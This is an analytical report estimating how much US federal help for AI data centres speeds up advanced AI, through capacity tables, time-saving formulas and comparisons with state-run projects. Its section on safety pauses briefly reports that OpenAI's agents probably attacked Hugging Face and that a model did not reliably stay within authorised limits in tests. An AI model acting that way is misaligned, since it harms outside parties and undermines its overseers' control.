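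Many data centres are missing from this count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the sites it tracks hold 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 78%. If the missing sites are similar to the tracked ones, the country has about 25 GW of server power for AI, with a corresponding range of 15 GW to 38 GW.

Other data suggest that 25 GW is about right. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including overheads. Goldman Sachs reported that American data centres of all kinds added 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and expected another 11.5 GW by the end of the year. Three-quarters of the 30 GW plus all of Goldman's additions comes to about 28 GW of server power. This total is probably too high, because some chips were not yet installed and some of the new data centres are not for AI.

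For future capacity, Globaia (2026) has republished Epoch AI's data as monthly totals, in a version from early September.

| Date | Tracked server power, worldwide | American part, if 75% |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.0 GW | 2 GW |
| September 2026 | 13.3 GW | 10 GW |
| January 2027, projected | 19.1 GW | 14 GW |
| January 2028, projected | 31.4 GW | 24 GW |
| January 2029, projected | 35.6 GW | 27 GW |

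The total hardly changes after January 2029, but only because Epoch AI leaves out planned sites until construction starts, which limits most of its projections to the next two or three years. It also misses many data centres below 100 MW, and its figures for single sites are approximate. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

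Leaving out sites that exist only on paper is sensible. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects data centres to use only a quarter of the power that developers of giant sites have planned. The Electric Power Research Institute's lowest forecast for 2030 includes most projects under construction but only a quarter of those in advanced planning, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

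Epoch AI also estimates, in *AI Chip Owners*, that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of these companies can borrow cheaply, so public credit would make little difference to the owners of most chips. But the estimates cover only ownership, so they can't show which chips are in the United States or which AI company is using them. Neither dataset is designed to measure the effect of government help, so a researcher would have to match each site to its permits, loans and leases by hand.

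### How to calculate the gain

The calculation multiplies the capacity that the help affected by the time it brought that capacity forward, and then by the share not displaced from elsewhere:

gain in gigawatt-years = capacity affected (GW) × time brought forward (years) × share not displaced

Suppose a permit lets a 1 GW site open six months early, but half of its equipment would otherwise have gone to other data centres. The gain is 1 GW × 0.5 years × 0.5 = 0.25 gigawatt-years. If the site would never have been built without the permit, all of its operating time counts. A 1 GW site that opened in January 2029 would then add 2 gigawatt-years by the end of 2030, or 1 gigawatt-year if half of its equipment would otherwise have been used elsewhere.

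Nobody knows for certain which projects the help affected. CREC's *Estimating the Influence of Incentives* (2020) recommends treating an incentive's influence as a probability instead of assuming it was decisive or irrelevant. If 2 GW of projects received help and there was a 10% chance that it changed their opening dates, the expected capacity affected would be 0.2 GW.

British officials use similar methods to evaluate housing schemes. HCA's *Additionality Guide* (2014), written for an English housing agency, starts with what would have happened anyway, then adjusts for displacement and other side effects. *The additionality of housing supply interventions* (2023), a study of about 100 English schemes, found more signs of displacement where developers were already building a lot. This evidence is indirect because it comes from house prices, but AI data centres in 2026 are an extreme case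 of building where others are already building a lot.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the help changed the opening date | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| Time brought forward | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share not displaced | 17% | 35% | 57% |
| Estimated gain for each gigawatt that received help | 0.001 GW-years | 0.023 GW-years | 0.137 GW-years |

The chances that an incentive changed a company's choice of location come from Bartik's review of state and local incentives. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives* gives his median results: 3.4% for studies with no obvious bias, 12.7% for all studies, and 23.5% for studies that probably exaggerate the effect. Because these studies measure whether companies changed location, they may overstate the effect of federal help on national capacity. But they may understate the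 effect of a faster grid connection, which is worth far more to a developer than a typical tax break.

The time saved is the least well supported of the three. The highest value, twelve months, comes from a simple example in which permits, construction and interconnection ran side by side and the grid connection was sped up. The other two values, six and three months, are a half and a quarter of that. The displacement figures depend on how easily suppliers can make more equipment, from 17% if supply is very tight to 57% if it is much looser. The middle value is a little below halfway between them because turbines, transformers and memory chips were all scarce in 2026.

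### How much capacity received help

The estimate covers help that federal officials had given or promised by late 2026. All the capacities are in server power.

- Announcements: Builders broke ground on five Stargate campuses, with 5.9 GW of planned capacity, after the White House launch. They open in stages, so half counts towards the 2028 estimate. Abilene doesn't count, because work there began before the launch.
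- Permits and grid connections: Tracked American sites should add about 12 GW in 2027 and 2028. New interruptible grid services may start only in March 2027, so 6 GW counts by the end of 2028. Assuming construction continues at the same pace, another 12 GW counts by the end of 2030.
- Federal land: Only the first 0.8 GW at Portsmouth counts, and it may open in 2028 on existing power lines.
- Energy Department loans: The two reactor restarts, the extra output from Constellation's reactors and Southern Company's new gas plants come to about 7.6 GW of power. That could support 5.8 GW of servers if all of it went to AI, with perhaps 2 GW available by the end of 2028.
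- Japanese loans: Portsmouth's first gas plant could support about 1.4 GW of servers.
- Purchases: No agency is known to have made a large commitment in advance. Amazon's planned 1.3 GW for federal agencies stands in for capacity that a company might build because it expects government customers, with half available by the end of 2028.

The Japanese loans need different assumptions because private lenders might never have financed such a large plant. The low estimate is zero because the turbines could have gone to another Ohio developer. The middle estimate assumes that the plant opens at the start of 2030 and that there is an even chance the loans were decisive. The high estimate assumes that the plant opens a year earlier and that the loans were certainly decisive.

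| Estimated gain in GW-years | 2028, low | 2028, middle | 2028, high | 2030, low | 2030, middle | 2030, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcements | <0.01 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Permits and grid connections | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 2.46 |
| Federal land | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 | <0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Energy Department loans | <0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
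| Japanese loans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.60 |
| Purchases | <0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | <0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Total | 0.02 | 0.28 | 1.70 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 5.95 |

The years are year-ends, and the totals come from unrounded figures.

These gains are small compared with what companies are building. If three-quarters of the capacity in Globaia's series is American, the tracked American sites will provide about 57 gigawatt-years from the start of 2025 to the end of 2028. The middle estimate of the gains is 0.5% of that total, and the high estimate is 3%. The true shares would be lower, because the total excludes sites that Epoch AI doesn't track.

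The totals probably count some capacity twice, because a Stargate campus may also benefit from a faster grid connection. The 2028 estimates are also slightly high because some of the months saved fall in 2029. If a site opens in October 2028 instead of April 2029, for example, only three of the six months saved fall in 2028.

The permits estimate could be too low if Epoch AI tracks less than half of the country's new capacity. The estimate also leaves out delays that governments cause. If the two-month halt on Texas permits held up 2.4 GW for that long, the delay would cancel out the middle estimate for permits by the end of 2028.

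The loans estimate leaves out the new transmission lines because nobody has published an estimate of how much sooner the loans will get them built. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to building the data centres themselves. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion in August 2026 and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth at the leading AI companies.

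### Which assumption matters most

The estimate depends most on the chance that the help changed the opening date. Raising only that chance from 3% to 24% increases the middle estimate for 2028 from 0.07 to 0.52 gigawatt-years. Raising only the time saved from three months to twelve increases it from 0.14 to 0.57, and changing only the share of capacity not displaced moves it from 0.14 to 0.46.

Most disagreements about the total are about what companies would have done anyway. If the Stargate launch brought all five later campuses forward by a year, it would be credited with about 2.1 gigawatt-years by the end of 2030, even with the middle assumption about displacement. That is more than twice the middle total for all kinds of help combined. The launch would get no credit if OpenAI's leases fully explain those campuses.

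The gains could exceed the high estimates, most likely through faster grid connections. If operators of 5 GW of data centres accepted occasional power cuts by mid-2029 and opened 18 months early as a result, the gain by the end of 2030 would be about 4.3 gigawatt-years, counting only the 57% not displaced. But the high total of 5.95 gigawatt-years by the end of 2030 requires every high assumption to be right at once, so it is much less likely than a figure near 1.

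### Better ways to measure it

#### Sites just above and below a threshold

Researchers could use the 100 MW threshold in President Trump's July 2025 order to help determine whether the order sped up construction. They could compare how long sites of 80 to 100 MW and sites of 100 to 120 MW took to open, before and after the order, and check whether that time fell only for the larger sites.

Epoch AI's data aren't suitable for this comparison. They include only sites with at least roughly 100 MW of server power, or about 130 MW with overheads, which leaves out most sites on both sides of the line. The power estimates are also too imprecise, since a site listed at 100 MW could easily have 75 MW or 135 MW.

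Utility records would be better, because they show how large a connection each developer requested and when. They would also show whether an unusual number of developers had requested just over 100 MW to qualify. Even a reliable result for 110 MW sites might not apply to gigawatt campuses, which wait longer for power.

#### Sites with and without federal land

SB Energy is developing both Portsmouth and a Stargate campus in Milam County, Texas, for OpenAI. The two sites are useful to compare because they have the same developer and tenant, but only Portsmouth has federal land. Researchers could measure the time from the first permit application to the first working servers at each site. According to Epoch AI, the first Milam building was due about 13 months after land clearing began.

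The Texas site has a different grid and different state regulators, so two sites can't settle the question. Comparing the four sites the Energy Department offered first with the other 12 on its list would be more convincing, but the department presumably picked the ones that seemed easiest to develop. Each site should also be compared with nearby private land that has similar access to power lines.

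#### Planned and actual dates

Researchers could compare the opening date a developer expected before receiving help with the actual date, and do the same for similar projects without help. If developers in both groups expected to open in January 2028, but the sites with help opened on time and the others opened nine months late, the help might have saved nine months.

The planned date has to come from a document written before the help and for some purpose other than publicity. Even official documents can conflict with conditions at the site. The stormwater permit for Stargate's New Mexico campus gives the end of 2027 as the completion date for the work it covers, but Epoch AI added a year after looking at the state of the site. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data centre projects, reported that no buildings had started going up there by April 2026, seven months after construction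 began. A comparison that used 2027 as the planned date might show a year of delay when the permit application had only been too optimistic.

The little evidence available doesn't suggest that the Stargate launch helped. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* concludes that Stargate sites are slower and more expensive than those of OpenAI's competitors. That doesn't prove the launch had no effect, because Stargate could have been even slower without it. Some campuses also depend on unusual power systems, such as the 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned in New Mexico.

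Comparing archived forecasts with actual capacity would also help. Globaia's September figures implied that the tracked sites would reach about 17.7 GW by late November 2026. Epoch AI counted 15.1 GW, even though it had added more sites by then. Part of the gap arises because Globaia draws a straight line between observations, which counts some of a building's capacity before it opens, so it would be better to compare opening dates building by building. Companies can also cause delays themselves. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025.

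### Why a company's word isn't enough

A company that received public money has good reasons to say that the money was decisive. The company may want more, and the officials who approved the money want to show that they spent it well. The claim is easy to make, and outsiders can't check it.

CREC notes that most public agencies try to limit incentives to investments that wouldn't go ahead in the same location without them. An applicant therefore has to say that it needs the help, whether or not it does. If an agency then counts every approved project as fully caused by its support, it is relying on a statement that it required applicants to make.

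Companies also bargain with governments. South Carolina raised an offer to BMW from $35 million to $150 million after BMW received a competing bid from Nebraska. According to BMW's internal documents, Nebraska wasn't a contender.

A company's statement that it didn't need help is usually more believable, because it goes against the company's interests. But a company sometimes has a reason to play down its need for public money. When Sam Altman said that OpenAI wanted no guarantees for its data centres, the company was facing accusations that it expected a bailout.

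## How much sooner would the extra capacity bring advanced AI?

At recent rates of compute growth, the federal help given or promised so far would bring advanced AI forward by a few days. The middle estimate is that this help adds about 0.5% to the capacity of the main American sites up to the end of 2028, which would bring advanced AI forward by one or two days. The high estimate is 3%, which would bring it forward by seven to ten days. The gain would be larger if compute growth slowed sharply, and smaller or zero if developers held back for safety reasons, as some did in 2026.

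### Turning compute into time

Suppose the compute behind the leading models grows by a factor of g every year, and government help multiplies it by m. Developers then reach any given amount of compute sooner by:

time gained in years = ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A developer that starts with an amount C has C × g^t after t years without help, and m × C × g^t with it. The help is therefore worth however long the developer would have taken to grow by a factor of m. Nobody needs to know how much compute advanced AI requires, because the time saved is the same for any threshold the developer hasn't yet reached.

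| Extra compute | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 3 times a year | Growth of 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |
| 3% | 7 days | 10 days | 27 days |
| 10% | 3 weeks | 1 month | Almost 3 months |
| 100% | 5 months | 8 months | 21 months |

Help matters more when growth is slow because a fast-growing developer would soon have had the extra compute anyway.

Each growth rate in the table has some basis. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, though there is little data on the most recent models. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If companies stopped raising their spending, growth would slow to about 1.5 times a year,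 because a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year.

Training compute probably can't keep growing fivefold a year. Developers have achieved that rate partly by training each model for longer, and Epoch AI thinks that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Leading models may reach that length around 2027. Training time has been growing by 1.4 times a year, so if it stopped growing, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five.

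The leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025, faster than the world's total. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers together start with 20% of all AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have about 80% within five years, and could then grow only as fast as chip production. To keep growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

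### Who gets the chips and what they do with them

The formula counts only compute that helps a leading developer make better models. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Other chips ran services such as Instagram's recommendation systems.

OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute. If a government added 1% to the world's AI compute and everyone got a proportional share, OpenAI would gain about three days at its fourfold growth rate. If OpenAI got all of it, its own compute would rise by 7% to 10%, a gain of 18 to 25 days. The higher figure may overstate the effect of Stargate's campuses, even though they are meant for OpenAI, because OpenAI could have rented other sites and computing capacity can change hands quickly. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus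 data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year.

A developer also has to divide its chips between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Chips that serve customers don't improve the next model, except by earning money to pay for it.

Better algorithms let a developer get the same result with less compute, so they also affect how much time extra capacity saves. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated that algorithmic progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 3.5 each year, though the estimate is very uncertain. If that progress continued at the same pace regardless of chip supply, the combined effect of training compute and algorithms would grow 17.5-fold a year. An extra 10% of compute would then save 12 days instead of three weeks.

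However, researchers need compute to find better algorithms. In the model Whitfill and colleagues use, progress in algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments, so extra chips speed up both training and research. Once the research has had time to catch up, the saving goes back to three weeks. The simple formula is about right if experiments are limited by compute, but it overestimates the saving if they are limited by researchers' time or ideas.

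### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to forecast AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute had grown at steady exponential rates for years, and the model implies that the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

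They then applied this to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. On that path, AI that can complete half of all month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that can complete 80% of them would arrive seven years later than the old trend implied. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

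To check the model, the researchers compared different sizes of two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. Doubling the training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%, and this pattern held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute. The researchers acknowledge that two families are not much evidence. Returns also seemed to diminish at the top of the range. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven.

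Their result doesn't depend much on leaving out human researchers. When they added staff as a second input, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder effect, reasoning that companies short of compute would invest more in algorithms.

The forecast dates are already too late because they start from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. More recent METR data, reproduced by Globaia, show it doubling every 129 days and reaching about 17 hours in April 2026, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the trend is roughly right, AI will reach a one-month time horizon, or about 166 working hours, around the middle of 2027. The slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins after that, so it would delay only later milestones.

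Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. In the model, spending on chips and research produces effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The share of work that AI can do rises with the logarithm of the effective compute in the largest training run, and the resulting economic growth pays for more chips. If AI needed 10,000 times as much effective compute to go from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, 10% more effective compute would automate less than one more percentage point of tasks.

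The dates in *GATE* depend on the settings a user chooses, and the model isn't well suited to measuring the effect of government help. In the model, a single planner decides how much the whole economy invests, so no project fails because a bank refused a loan. Users can test subsidies for AI research, taxes on hardware or limits on large training runs. They can also change how much more it costs to add chips quickly, which would be a reasonable way to represent faster permits or grid connections. But they would need another source for how much those policies reduce that extra cost.

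### AI that speeds up AI research

Compute could matter less, or in a different way, if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback from better AI to faster research. Whether progress accelerates depends on the strengths of all the links in this loop, multiplied together. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI leads to research that improves it by another 8%, and that leads to another 6.4%. The gains shrink each time and eventually stop. If the second improvement were 12% instead, each gain would be larger than the last. By the paper's rough calculation, the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration,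 but it seems to be getting stronger.

Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that shortages of data, experiments or compute could stop an acceleration early, though they didn't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming. If compute were the limit, extra compute would be particularly valuable because it would keep the loop going. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that AI could one day design its own successor "given enough compute".

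Disputed evidence suggests that AI development has already sped up at Anthropic. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He based this on the company's report that it was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, but some of his colleagues disagreed. In November 2026, according to Globaia, a METR team that had seen internal data concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. The team attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It saw no clear shortage of compute, data or ideas in the following 12 months. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these conclusions.

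If AI progress has become twice as fast without extra chips, 10% more training compute brings advanced AI forward by roughly half as many days as before. This estimate could be too low, because AI systems that do research also need chips. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform in August, and more compute would let it run more agents or have them do more experiments.

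The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, includes this kind of feedback in its model. The model estimates how much effective compute a milestone needs and when a leading company will have that much. One milestone is the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

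By August, AI Futures Project had three ways of estimating the compute needed, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. It reported that all three gave similar dates. With Brendan Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

METR's findings at Anthropic then led to much earlier forecasts. Globaia reports that in November all six of the group's authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match the best human experts at almost every mental task before 2028. They called the analysis highly preliminary. Other forecasters pointed out that a one-time jump would fit METR's data equally well. If the jump came from a single larger training run, they said, superintelligence might arrive around 2030 instead.

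If the November forecasts are right, most federal help will come too late to affect those milestones. Portsmouth won't open before 2028, and PJM doesn't plan to offer its early grid connections until March 2027. The extra capacity could still let companies run more copies of a highly capable AI system once they have one.

### When developers stop for safety

More chips don't bring a model forward if its developer has decided not to train it yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It later paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of that type until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several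 weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

A two-week pause by every leading developer would lose about ten times as much time as federal help saves in the middle estimate. The actual pauses probably delayed overall progress by less than two weeks, because they covered only some kinds of training and rivals kept working. Withholding a finished model delays only its public use, since the company may still be able to use it for research.

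During a pause, the developer can use the extra capacity to serve customers or test safeguards. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July, according to Globaia. More chips could end the pause sooner if a shortage of them is slowing safety tests, but they won't help much if the developer is waiting for engineers to build a more secure testing environment.

The developer can also make up some of the lost time afterwards. A training run that would have taken 90 days takes about 82 with 10% more compute, if the developer can use all the extra chips efficiently. But it couldn't catch up this way if a law or an agreement between companies limited the size of training runs.

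The AI Futures Project forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically possible, so they leave out pauses. The group thinks no company is on track to keep a superhuman AI researcher under control, and it would like an industry-wide halt followed by an international agreement. Under such an agreement, the date of advanced AI would depend mainly on when governments allowed training to resume, and new data centres would have little effect on it.

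### Could help be worth years?

Supporters of government help could reply that its main benefit is left out when we count only how much earlier data centres open. Private builders can pay for today's growth, but they may run out of money or power in the late 2020s. If public help kept compute growing then, it would raise the growth rate, which can save far more time than a one-off increase in compute.

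Suppose a milestone needs 100 times as much compute as developers have today. They would reach it in 4.2 years if compute tripled every year, but in 11.4 years if it grew by only 50% a year. Government help that prevented such a slowdown would bring the milestone forward by about seven years. Even raising growth from 50% to 60% a year would bring it forward by about 19 months. The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues found supports the idea that slower compute growth could delay milestones by years, though the slowdown they studied came from OpenAI's spending plans, not from a lack of finance or power.

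To raise the growth rate, however, the government would have to add more capacity every year. In the example where compute grows by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.5, developers would need 7% more compute after one year and 38% more after five. That is far more than the 0.5% or even the 3% estimated for existing federal help. The Energy Department's entire lending authority is only about a third of the $1 trillion that the industry may spend in 2027.

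Public money could be more useful in a short financial crisis. If lenders stopped funding data centres for a year, federal guarantees that kept construction going might save most of that year. They would work best if lenders had panicked while demand for AI was still strong. If demand had really fallen, developers would have less reason to use the new sites for larger training runs.

The case for acting early is stronger for power, because a transmission line takes about ten years to build and a company that discovers a shortage in 2029 can't fix it quickly. In the AI Futures Project model, compute growth also slows over time, so a 1% increase in compute would save more time in the 2030s than it does now, though it would also take many more gigawatts. But a reactor or transmission line that opens in the 2030s can bring advanced AI forward only if advanced AI hasn't arrived by then.

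## Would a state-run programme be faster?

Under ordinary government rules, a state-run programme would probably take about two years longer than a private company to open a new gigawatt of computing capacity. With wartime powers, it might be a few months faster than a company that gets government help, but the government could lend most of those powers to companies. The state could gain more time by pooling existing chips, though it would have to take many of them from paying customers.

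### The companies already outspend Apollo

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4% of national output in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, use 0.8% for Apollo's peak, but that figure covers all of NASA's spending. The Congressional Research Service's budget figures imply about 0.6% for the whole agency.

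The American economy now produces about $33 trillion a year. That figure combines the second-quarter total in the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* with the growth rate in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

The four largest spenders' plans for 2026 come to 2.2% of that, but they include warehouses and foreign sites. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) excludes most of the spending on those, adds other companies and arrives at $581 billion of AI investment inside the United States.

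| Spending | Share of American output | At today's output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% | $130bn |
| Apollo, peak year | 0.4% | $130bn |
| All of NASA at Apollo's peak, Berg and Ho | 0.8% | $260bn |
| AI investment in the United States, 2026 | 1.8% | $581bn |
| Four largest spenders' plans, worldwide, 2026 | 2.2% | $720–740bn |

A new Manhattan Project costing $130 billion would add at most 22% to what companies are already investing. At $50 billion per gigawatt, $130 billion would buy 2.6 GW of capacity. If 65% of the equipment would otherwise have gone to private sites, the net gain would be 0.9 GW, or less than a month of growth at recent rates. To match private investment, Congress would have to spend more than four times the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Goldman Sachs expects private investment to reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027.

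### What Epoch AI thought a national project could do

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027. That is 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times as many as for the largest model at the time. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 GW might support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 calculations by 2030.

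Berg and Ho assumed that the government would pool private chips, have ample political support and spend the same share of national output on the project as it spent on NASA at its peak. They estimated the size of the run in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10^29 calculations if chips' performance per dollar improved by 30% each year. Extending the trend in Nvidia's American sales gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for a run of about 3 × 10^29 calculations.

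They said the project would reach this scale about two years early, and credited about one of those years to pooling alone. They also listed several risks. A war over Taiwan might cut off the chips, and extra demand would raise prices. Developers also need time for trial runs before they can safely scale up a model, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5.

Their estimate that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 GW looks much too low. They apparently assumed that a chip working at 40% of its top speed draws 40% of its full power, but a chip in training draws much more than that. At the efficiency of Abilene or Colossus 2, the same computing would need 18 to 22 GW of server power, more than the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide. Newer chips would need less power, but the project would still have to train one model across many campuses, because the largest has only about 1 GW.

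The chips have arrived sooner than Berg and Ho expected. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025. If three-quarters were in the United States and the stock tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025, the country passed 27 million around the middle of the year. Private companies have therefore probably bought as many chips as the national project was supposed to have by the end of 2027, but they haven't used them all on one model.

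### Where the state could gain time

OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or two to three million H100 equivalents. All the American chips together would have been five to seven times as many. OpenAI's compute grows fourfold a year, so a project that could use all those chips would be 14 to 17 months ahead of OpenAI.

But most of those chips belonged to cloud companies, so merging only the independent labs would gain much less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million H100 equivalents. That is at most twice what OpenAI had alone, so merging the three would gain six months or less.

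Governments have pooled computers quickly before. In March 2020 the White House, IBM and others took about a week to set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers access to supercomputers owned by national laboratories, universities and technology companies. But the owners volunteered their machines, and the consortium matched each research project to a suitable one. It never tried to run one enormous job on all of them, which is the hard part of training a single model.

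Priority for scarce equipment could also save time. When General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project in September 1942, its low priority rating was holding up supplies. Within days, he got the authority to use the top rating, AAA. The Defense Production Act could give a modern programme similar priority, but the resulting delays would fall largely on other data centres.

The state can also override people who refuse to have a project near them. In late 1942 the army took about 59,000 acres in Tennessee for the Oak Ridge plants and made roughly 3,000 people leave, some with only a few weeks' notice. The developers of Portsmouth had no such power and had to take three and a half hours of questions from residents. A government today seems unlikely to clear land this way for anything short of a war, and Ohio's voters have already objected to ordinary zoning decisions.

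### Where it could lose time

The Manhattan Project avoided the usual struggle over money because almost nobody in Congress knew what it was for. In February 1944 the leaders of Congress gave it what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". The original plan was to spend $148 million from 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. The first test came in July 1945.

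Public projects in peacetime can't count on that. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, in October 1993, after its estimated cost more than doubled. The government had already spent about $2 billion and dug more than 14 miles of tunnel.

The Pentagon's attempt to buy cloud computing for its whole organisation shows how long contracting can take. The Pentagon asked for bids for the contract, called JEDI, in July 2018 and planned to choose a winner that September. It chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, a judge stopped the work, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies in December 2022, more than four years after it had planned to choose a winner. These companies already had data centres, so none of the delay came from construction.

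| Public project | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| JEDI cloud contract | Award in September 2018 | Cancelled in 2021, replaced in December 2022 |
| Aurora supercomputer | Delivery in 2018 | Open to all researchers in January 2025 |
| Watts Bar 2 reactor | Operation by 2013 | Operation in October 2016 |
| Superconducting Super Collider | Operation around 1999 | Cancelled in October 1993 |

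Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, is the closest of these to an AI data centre. The Energy Department ordered it from Intel in 2015, but Intel dropped the chip it had planned to use. The department then asked for a much more powerful machine by 2021, and Intel was late with the new chips. Aurora is not the machine the department first ordered, so it is a little unfair to call it seven years late. But a private developer could more easily have switched to a different supplier.

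Private builders can be just as late, even with public credit. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority finished its Watts Bar 2 reactor at least three years behind the schedule it set in 2007. Georgia Power's Vogtle 3 reactor, which had federal loan guarantees, opened about seven years late. This doesn't show that the state is better at building reactors, because Vogtle was a new design and Watts Bar was already more than half built.

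A programme that seized data centres without clear authority from Congress could lose them in court. President Truman took over the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

Hiring could take longer than building. The normal federal salary scale stops a little below $200,000, far less than leading AI researchers earn. Even in wartime, recruiting was difficult for reasons other than pay. Robert Oppenheimer first agreed to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, but several of those he most wanted refused to work in a military laboratory. The University of California ran it instead.

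Another risk is that researchers would refuse to move to a secure site. In 2019 the Agriculture Department told about 400 staff at two research agencies to move from Washington to Kansas City. Only about a third agreed to go. AI researchers would have far better offers elsewhere, though many might accept a move they thought essential to national security. The programme would also have to combine software and training methods that the labs had developed separately, and its chips might sit partly idle until it did.

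### Months to one gigawatt

These cases let us compare the routes to one new gigawatt. Large private sites typically take about 27 months from land clearing. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that many are designed to reach full capacity within two years. In the table, we add six months for permits and assume that government help, when it works, saves six months in total.

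| Route | Months before work starts | Months of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
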